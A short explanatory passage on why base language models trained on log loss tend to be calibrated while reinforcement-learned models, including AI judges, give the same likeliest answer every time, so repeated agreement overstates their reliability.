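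Their explanation starts from the log loss that base models minimise. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, slightly lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, so training should remove this easily corrected error. To make the correction, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. That prediction is much harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. The researchers prove some steps of this argument and support the others with experiments.

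The argument does not cover reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the likelier of two answers is right 70% of the time. If the model gives that answer with probability a, its average reward is

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a),

which is highest when a is 1. The best policy gives the most likely answer every time, so its measured confidence is 100% and its accuracy 70%. A penalty for moving away from the base model would soften this effect, but the reward itself favours the most likely answer and gives the model no reason to preserve its probability.

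An overseer who asks such a model the same question 20 times may therefore get the same verdict 20 times, even if that verdict has a 30% chance of being wrong. Many AI judges, including those that Sheng and colleagues tested, also reason step by step before they give a rating. Agreement among repeated answers is not a safe substitute for comparing the judges' verdicts with correct labels.
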